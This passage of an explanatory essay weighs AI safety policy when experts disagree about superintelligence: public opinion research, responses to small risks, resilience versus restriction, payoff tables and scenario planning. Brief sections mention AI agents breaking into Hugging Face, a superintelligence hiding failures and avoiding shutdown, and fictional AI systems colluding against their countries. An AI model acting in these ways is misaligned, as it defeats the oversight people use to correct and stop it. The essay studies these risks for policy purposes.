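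Focus groups came closer to testing whether support for safeguards depends on fear of catastrophe. Engagious, a commercial research firm, held two rounds with conservative and liberal men and women in July and August 2026. In these "dial tests", participants turn a dial to show how they feel about a message as they hear it. Its *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports that people in the first round supported six proposed measures whether or not they worried about catastrophic risks. The measures Engagious recommends include government tests of AI systems, compulsory incident reporting and a "kill switch". Conservatives were more willing to accept specific measures like these than "more regulation" in general.

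In the first round, the script argued that people should worry about catastrophe because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies, had warned about it. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives didn't. In August, Engagious replaced these warnings with the story of the Hugging Face break-in, which most participants had not heard of. Many were horrified, and a danger that had seemed like scaremongering now seemed plausible to them.

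This is weak evidence. Engagious doesn't give the number of participants, and focus groups are too small to represent the public. The firm was trying to write a persuasive script, and it also changed other parts between rounds. For instance, it dropped the claim that AI makes people dumber and admitted that the risks sound like science fiction, so the new story may not have been the only reason for the change.

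An incident might persuade people better than a warning does. To accept a warning from the head of an AI company, people have to trust his judgement and motives, and he may profit from making his product sound powerful. They need less trust to believe a company's own report that AI agents attacked it. The break-in was only modest evidence about when superintelligence will arrive, if it ever does, but it apparently did more to make catastrophe seem plausible than the forecasts of three people who are trying to build superintelligence.

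If people support safeguards for reasons unrelated to superintelligence, telling them it is improbable may not reduce that support much, especially for measures that also help with ordinary accidents and crime. Support for a ban on smarter-than-human AI could fall more, because there is less reason to ban something that nobody is likely to build. None of these studies tested this by measuring support before and after telling people the probability was low, and none tested whether people would pay for the safeguards.

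### How people treat small probabilities

In *Insurance for Low-Probability Hazards* (1993), Gary McClelland, William Schulze and Don Coursey had participants bid for insurance against losing money in a laboratory experiment. When the probability of a loss was very low, the bids split into two clusters. Some people bid nothing, as if the loss couldn't happen, while others bid far more than the expected loss, which is a natural guide to what the insurance is worth.

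The 20% average that Hartley and colleagues found for job loss could be misleading, since it is compatible with most workers answering near 20% or with many answering zero and some answering 60%. Suppose, similarly, that people bid to avoid a 1% chance of losing $40, an expected loss of 40 cents. If half bid nothing and half bid $2, the average bid is $1. A researcher who saw only that average might conclude that people are somewhat too cautious, and would miss that half are five times too cautious while the rest take no precautions.

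If people treat superintelligence as these participants treated unlikely losses, a lower estimate would reduce some people's concern much more than others'. If experts lowered the probability of an AI catastrophe from 10% to 1%, the expected loss would fall by nine-tenths, but some people might stop caring altogether while others stayed almost as worried as before. The effect on politics would depend on how many people were in each group. A campaigner who called the risk "negligible" might then do more to stop people preparing than one who gave a number, because the word makes it easier to treat the probability as zero.

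The result may not apply directly to AI. The participants could lose only modest amounts, and the experimenters told them the true probability, which nobody knows for superintelligence. They were also buying protection for themselves, whereas AI safety funded by taxes would protect everyone, including people who pay nothing. A voter may be unwilling to pay because she expects others to, or because she doubts that the government will spend the money well.

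Nobody seems to have run a similar experiment on AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's comparison of percentages with "1-in-X" odds tested how people state a probability, not how they respond to one. To test their response, researchers could tell randomly chosen groups that experts put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 0.1%, 1%, 10% or 50%, and tell another group only that it is "very unlikely". They could then ask each person how much extra tax they would pay for a programme that halved the risk. They could also let people divide a real bonus between themselves and a safety charity, since the petition experiment showed that people may not do what they say they will.

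The individual answers would be more useful than the averages. If most people in the 0.1% group offered a little, low estimates would weaken support for preparation gradually. If many offered nothing and the rest offered as much as people in the 10% group, the public would be reacting much as the insurance bidders did. The researchers would also have to ask people whether they believed the number they read. Menon and Zhang didn't test how credible people found the forecasts, so some of their readers may have ignored the year 2026 because they didn't believe it.

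## Which preparations make sense when the probability is disputed?

Governments have to choose safeguards while their advisers still disagree about how likely superintelligence is. Many safeguards are useful whoever turns out to be right. The choice is hard because some measures that reduce the danger from superintelligence could make ordinary AI more harmful, and some that make ordinary AI safer could make superintelligence harder to control.

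Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor describe this dilemma in *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. They count even transformative technologies such as electricity and the internet as normal. They think AI will transform society over decades and that people can stay in control of it without drastic policies. They worry less about superintelligence than about people using AI to commit terrorism, undermine democracy or, most commonly, make money in ways that increase inequality.

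Nonproliferation policies limit how many actors can obtain powerful AI. A government might require a licence to build it, restrict chip exports, or forbid companies from publishing a model's weights, the learned numbers needed to run a copy. If superintelligence might escape human control, it helps to have few developers to watch. But those developers would also gain market power, and many businesses would depend on the same few models. A flaw in one model could then endanger all its users, much as computer worms in the 2000s spread through the many machines running Microsoft Windows. In slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan adds that nonproliferation makes shocks more sudden. For example, if somebody leaked a restricted model, attackers could start using abilities that most defenders had never dealt with.

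Publishing a model's weights lets competitors, universities and defenders use the model, but nobody can recall it if it proves uncontrollable. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that governments can resolve this trade-off by compromise, and they refuse to weigh the outcomes by probabilities they consider baseless. They call instead for policies that people with very different values can accept, and that remain useful, or at least harmless, if the assumptions behind them are wrong.

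### Measures that both sides want

"AI as Normal Technology" mainly proposes resilience, a society's capacity to withstand and recover from harm from any source. It sorts resilience measures into four groups and calls three of them "no regret", meaning they should help however AI develops.

| Group | Examples | "No regret"? |
|---|---|---|
| Protecting society in general | A free press, fair labour markets | Yes |
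| Groundwork for defences and policy | Research on AI risks, transparency rules for developers, technical experts in government, international cooperation | Yes |
| Warnings and defences | Early warning systems, incident reporting, protection for whistleblowers and independent researchers, AI tools for defenders | Yes |
| Spreading AI and its oversight more widely | Competition, open model releases, several regulators instead of one | No, because it could make superintelligence harder to control |

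They would pursue the measures in the last row cautiously and be ready to change course if AI develops differently than they expect. Changing course is difficult with open releases, because a government can forbid new ones but can't retrieve copies people already have.

People with very different forecasts agree on many preparations. In November 2025, Narayanan, Kapoor and three *AI 2027* authors published a joint essay in Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. The *AI 2027* authors had median dates of 2030, 2033 and 2035 for AI that can do virtually everything the best humans can, only faster and cheaper. Narayanan and Kapoor expected humans to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least the next 50 years. Yet all five wanted developers to disclose their safety measures, independent auditors to test systems during and after training, and governments to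 hire people who understand the technology. They also agreed that current AI systems should not have autonomous control of nuclear weapons, data centres or government decisions.

The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, calls them "maybe 75% allies". This is good evidence that people can support the same safeguards without agreeing on a probability. Agreement is easier because the joint essay doesn't specify what should happen if an auditor finds a system unsafe. Someone would then have to decide whether to stop the company from releasing it, and the two camps disagree about that kind of restriction.

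### Unusual powers

In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, the journalist Derek Thompson (2026) praised *AI as Normal Technology* and agreed that AI's economic effects looked normal so far, since growth was average and American unemployment was below 5%. But he asked what would happen if the essay was wrong and AI began to improve itself, which cars never did even though they changed the world.

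In their May 2026 reply for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan quote a later passage of Thompson's essay. Thompson writes that he can understand a plan to treat AI as abnormal, with "extraordinary regulations" to stop companies from selling products that are too dangerous, and he concludes that AI is abnormal. One of his reasons is that AI systems acquire dangerous abilities that even their developers don't know about. If so, a law that listed forbidden abilities would miss some dangerous ones, while a general power to block releases would not depend on a list.

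Kapoor and Narayanan consider a policy more extraordinary the more it restricts people because of harms that haven't happened yet, burdens people who wouldn't cause the harm, or relies on emergency powers instead of ordinary lawmaking. An emergency order against publishing model weights would do all three. They consider voluntary testing before release much milder, and think it could give defenders time to prepare if done well.

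They accept that restricting access to advanced AI "might be helpful in the short run", but expect the benefit to be brief because models with published weights are only months behind the best closed ones. Nuclear weapons need enriched uranium, which is hard to obtain, yet nonproliferation has still required decades of diplomacy and sometimes military confrontation. They see no comparable physical obstacle to copying AI.

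Delaying a model's general release by a few months could still help if people use the time well. Suppose a new model can find 1,000 serious flaws in widely used software, and its developer gives defenders access three months before everyone else. If defenders repair 250 flaws a month, attackers will have 250 left to exploit. If they can afford to repair only 50 a month, 850 will remain. A temporary restriction therefore helps much more if society also pays for repairs.

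The gap of a few months measures how quickly followers catch up with a leader, not how quickly they would advance if the leaders had to stop. Nonproliferation may therefore be a poor way to keep existing abilities from spreading, but a halt that bound every leading developer could delay superintelligence for longer. Such a halt would need international enforcement, and Kapoor and Narayanan expect the restrictions to become harsher as computing gets cheaper.

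Some researchers favor strengthening defenses where attackers could do damage. In cybersecurity, they support measures such as paying people who report flaws and helping schools, hospitals and power grids test their systems. Precautions against biological weapons include screening orders for synthetic DNA and tracking dangerous materials, because an attacker who gets instructions from AI still needs supplies, equipment and practical skill. These precautions also work against someone who learned the method from a book.

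Resilience is difficult in practice because so many people have to act. Legislators must provide money, agencies must cooperate, and thousands of hospitals must improve their defences, whereas a president acting alone can pressure a handful of companies. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the American government's record on resilience has been underwhelming. They take this as a reason to improve ordinary policymaking, but someone who expects superintelligence within five years may doubt that there is time.

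### Would resilience be enough against superintelligence?

The AI Futures Project agrees that monitoring and layered defences are useful while AI is roughly as capable as people, but expects them to fail against AI that is far more capable. It borrows a comparison from the computer scientist James Mickens. A good password protects someone from ordinary criminals but not from Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, which has the resources to find another way in. Intelligence agencies know this about one another, so they also work hard to keep their own agents loyal. The equivalent for AI is alignment with human values.

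This also casts doubt on one of the "no regret" measures, giving defenders better AI. Plans for AI-assisted defence have to assume that the defenders' AI is aligned. The AI Futures Project argues that there is no defence if both the attackers' and the defenders' systems are misaligned. In the worst ending of *AI 2027*, a fictional scenario, American and Chinese systems make a deal with each other instead of protecting their countries.

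An attacker that keeps trying is much harder to stop than one that tries once. Suppose, for illustration, that a set of defences blocks 90% of attempts to cause an irreversible catastrophe. The chance of catastrophe is 10% with one attempt, but 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%, with 20 independent attempts. If people notice the first failed attempt and switch off the attacking system, the chance stays at 10%. Early warning and a reliable way to shut systems down could therefore matter more than blocking 95% of attempts instead of 90%, which would still leave a 64% risk over 20 attempts.

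A system that understood this would try to hide its failures or avoid being switched off. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that organisations don't give important powers to untested systems, and that an AI which misbehaved in small tasks would not be given larger ones. They treat deception as an engineering problem and expect AI to help people detect it. This is plausible for systems that people can test thoroughly, but a superintelligence might behave well in every test. Even OpenAI's agents got past the defences of Hugging Face, a company that specialises in AI.

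Narayanan and Kapoor don't really claim that resilience would be enough against superintelligence. They decline to plan for anything beyond the world they describe, and compare doing so to trying to predict electricity at the start of the Industrial Revolution. In the joint essay for Asterisk, they accept that their view would have failed or stopped being useful if AI as capable as the best humans were in use within a decade. Their case for relying on resilience therefore depends on superintelligence being distant, though they avoid giving a probability.

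If superintelligence arrived soon, resilience would probably still reduce the harm people could do with it, and might give enough warning to stop a careless developer. But relying on resilience against a system that could outwit the defenders would be rash, because humanity could not recover from extinction. Nonproliferation alone wouldn't be enough either, because limiting superintelligence to two companies would not make their systems safe if neither knew how to align them.

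The AI Futures Project prefers rules for the big AI companies and treaties between countries to a ban on open models that leaves those companies alone, which it says hardly anyone wants. It thinks rules and treaties would reduce both the concentration of power and the danger of misalignment. If it is right, the dilemma is less severe than Narayanan and Kapoor believe, since a rule that slows the leading companies doesn't help them dominate the market. But governments would need to inspect data centres to enforce a treaty, so some of the power that companies lost would pass to the state.

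### Who can agree on resilience?

Suppose a government has to choose one of three policies. The invented numbers below are gains and losses compared with doing nothing.

| Policy | Superintelligence arrives | AI stays ordinary |
|---|---|---|
| Restriction | +100 | −20 |
| Resilience | +30 | +5 |
| Open release | −40 | +8 |

If p is the probability of superintelligence, the expected values are

restriction: 100p − 20(1 − p) = 120p − 20

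resilience: 30p + 5(1 − p) = 25p + 5

open release: −40p + 8(1 − p) = 8 − 48p

Resilience is better than open release if p is above 3/73 (about 4%) and better than restriction if p is below 25/95 (about 26%).

| p | Restriction | Resilience | Open release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | −18.8 | 5.3 | 7.5 |
| 5% | −14.0 | 6.3 | 5.6 |
| 25% | 10.0 | 11.3 | −4.0 |
| 50% | 40.0 | 17.5 | −16.0 |

Someone who puts p at 5% and someone who puts it at 25% should both choose resilience, so they don't need to settle their dispute before acting.

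Compromise can't win over people outside that range. A person who puts p at 50% expects to lose 22.5 units by settling for resilience, and will keep arguing for restriction unless someone changes her estimate or her view of the payoffs. Mixing restriction and release doesn't help either. If a government restricted half of all models and released the rest, and the effects averaged out, the payoff would be +30 if superintelligence arrives, the same as for resilience, and −6 if it doesn't, which is 11 units worse.

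People can still accept a policy they don't consider best. At every value of p, resilience is better than at least one of the alternatives. The person who puts p at 1% and the person who puts it at 50% would each prefer resilience to the other's favourite, so they might both vote for it if neither could win outright.

The range depends heavily on the payoffs. If resilience were worthless against superintelligence, as the AI Futures Project fears it might be, its payoff would fall from +30 to zero, and it would be the best policy only for p between about 7% and 20%. If restriction mostly failed because people copied the models anyway, its payoff might fall from +100 to +40, and resilience would be better for p up to about 71%. Two people who both put p at 40% but disagree about these payoffs could therefore choose different policies.

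Decision rules that don't use probabilities can also disagree about which policy to choose. Resilience is the only policy in the example with a gain in both columns, so it meets Narayanan and Kapoor's demand for robustness. Another such rule, minimax regret, measures how far each policy falls short of the best policy for each future, then picks the one whose largest shortfall is smallest. Resilience falls 70 units short if superintelligence arrives. Restriction falls at most 28 units short, when AI stays ordinary, so restriction is the choice under this rule. A "no regret" measure is worth having in both futures, but adopting only that measure could still leave a large shortfall in one of them.

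### The costs of preparing for something that doesn't come

The −20 in the example represents the harm from restrictions that turn out to be unnecessary. Critics expect such restrictions to waste money, damage trust and create lasting government powers. These harms are plausible, but the evidence is much better for some than for others.

The claim that preparing for superintelligence misdirects effort is mostly a prediction. O'Shaughnessy (2023), in *How Hype Over AI Superintelligence Could Lead Policy Astray*, pointed out that commitments the White House had negotiated with AI companies covered only future models more powerful than any existing one. He thought this let the companies avoid responsibility for products they were already selling, but he doesn't show that the White House would otherwise have obtained stricter promises about those products. He also predicted that compulsory licences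 would make it hard for small companies to compete.

Donovan (2025), in *What Happens When 'Superintelligence' Doesn't Appear in a Few Months?*, warned that governments could neglect education, clean energy and climate monitoring because they expect superintelligence to solve their problems. He added that society would already have changed even if superintelligence never came. He had seen promises of a quick breakthrough in fusion energy divert money from difficult engineering. But his warning is about trying to build superintelligence, which costs much more than preparing for it, so a safety researcher could agree with all of it.

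Some evidence suggests that preparations have not crowded out other work. The AI Futures Project estimates that papers on concerns such as bias and fairness outnumber papers on catastrophic misalignment by at least ten to one at major AI conferences. The group has an interest in making its own field look neglected, but its estimate would have to be wrong by a large factor for superintelligence to dominate research. In Hoes and Gilardi's experiments, headlines about catastrophe did not make people care less about present harms.

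There is some evidence that failed warnings reduce trust. After GPT-5's disappointing launch, White House advisers dismissed warnings about imminent AGI. The wider public might also stop listening after several such disappointments, but that is still a prediction. Even accurate warnings will often look mistaken. If a catastrophe has a 5% chance of happening each year, there is about a 60% chance that ten years will pass without one. Campaigners can limit the loss of trust by stating the probability from the start, because ten years without a catastrophe would discredit a warning of "5% a year" less than a warning of "soon".

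O'Shaughnessy predicted a loss of trust for a different reason. He thought people would turn against a government that planned for superintelligence while they worried about their jobs and about companies using their likenesses without payment. A government could avoid this by dealing with those complaints at the same time.

The worry that government powers will outlast the reason for them has the best historical support, but the evidence is mixed. Kapoor and Narayanan describe how the American government restricted exports of encryption software, arguing that it would help criminals hide their messages, and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. Court rulings and executive action eventually removed the restrictions, and encryption now protects online banking and shopping. After the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995, the first draft of a Senate bill would have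 made it a crime to distribute any bomb-making information on the internet. The version that became law covered only people who knowingly helped someone commit a crime. But the surveillance the FBI built up after terrorists began to use dynamite kept expanding.

The threat from dynamite was real, so that case doesn't show what happens to powers created for a danger that never arrives. The encryption case shows that courts and officials can undo a restriction, though it may take years. Kapoor and Narayanan predict that AI controls would become a permanent extension of government power. Legislators could make that outcome less likely by having each restriction expire unless they vote to renew it.

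These losses affect who should support restriction. If an unnecessary restriction caused a loss of 5 units instead of 20, resilience would stop being the best policy at a p of 12.5% instead of 26%. Someone who puts p at 20% should therefore care a great deal whether the critics' predictions are right.

### Planning for several futures

Governments can also prepare by planning what they would do in each of several possible futures. In *Scenario Planning for an A(G)I Future* (2023), the economist Anton Korinek compared this to spreading investments over many assets. He proposed three scenarios, each of which he thought had a more than 10% chance of happening: AI affects the economy like earlier technologies, AGI arrives within 20 years, or AGI arrives within five. In his slides *Labor Market Challenges in the Age of AI* (Joint Vienna Institute, 2024), he kept the 10% threshold and described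 the fastest scenario as AGI within three to five years.

Korinek wants governments to test their existing institutions against every scenario. A tax system that relies on wages might work well if AI creates new jobs but collapse if machines do most of the work. If an institution would fail in some scenarios, a government can change it gradually or start a small programme that it can expand later. One of his examples is a small basic income. Paying 100 million adults $50 a month would cost $60 billion a year, and $1,000 a month would cost $1.2 trillion. Only the fast scenarios might justify the larger sum, but a government already making the small payments would know whom to pay and how to reach them.

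He also recommends watching for signs of which scenario is coming true, such as AI test scores, investment, and how widely businesses use AI. A government that waited for wages to fall could react too late, because in the economic model he uses, wages rise at first in all three scenarios and collapse only when the economy gets close to AGI. A finance ministry might therefore see several good years just before it needed the larger payments, so it would do better to decide in advance which signs should trigger them.

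This method requires less agreement than a cost-benefit calculation. An official who gives AGI within five years a 15% chance and one who gives it a 60% chance can both accept that it deserves a plan. But officials still have to decide which scenarios are likely enough to include. Someone who gives it a 1% chance would leave it out under Korinek's 10% threshold, however high the stakes.

The International Monetary Fund (IMF) tried scenario planning in December 2025, at a workshop it organised with Korinek's research initiative. *Global Economic and Financial Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (Barhoumi, de Carvalho and colleagues, 2026) reports that about 50 IMF staff and outside experts compared two futures, one in which businesses adopt AI slowly and unevenly and one in which it spreads very fast. In both futures, participants expected taxes on wages to raise less money and support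 tied to employment to work less well. They favoured better taxation of capital income and benefits that don't depend on having a job, and advised against a crude tax on robots.

Barhoumi and colleagues conclude that governments can't assume any single future and need policies that work in many. But both of the workshop's scenarios assumed that by the early 2030s AI would be capable of a wide range of mental and physical work. The participants set aside the question of whether this would happen, so the exercise can't show which of their proposals would be worth having if AI progress stalled. It also dealt with jobs, taxes and banks, and a better tax system wouldn't stop a superintelligence that people couldn't control. To find out which measures are "no regret", governments would have to test the same proposals against a future in which AI progress stalls and one in which people lose control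 of AI.
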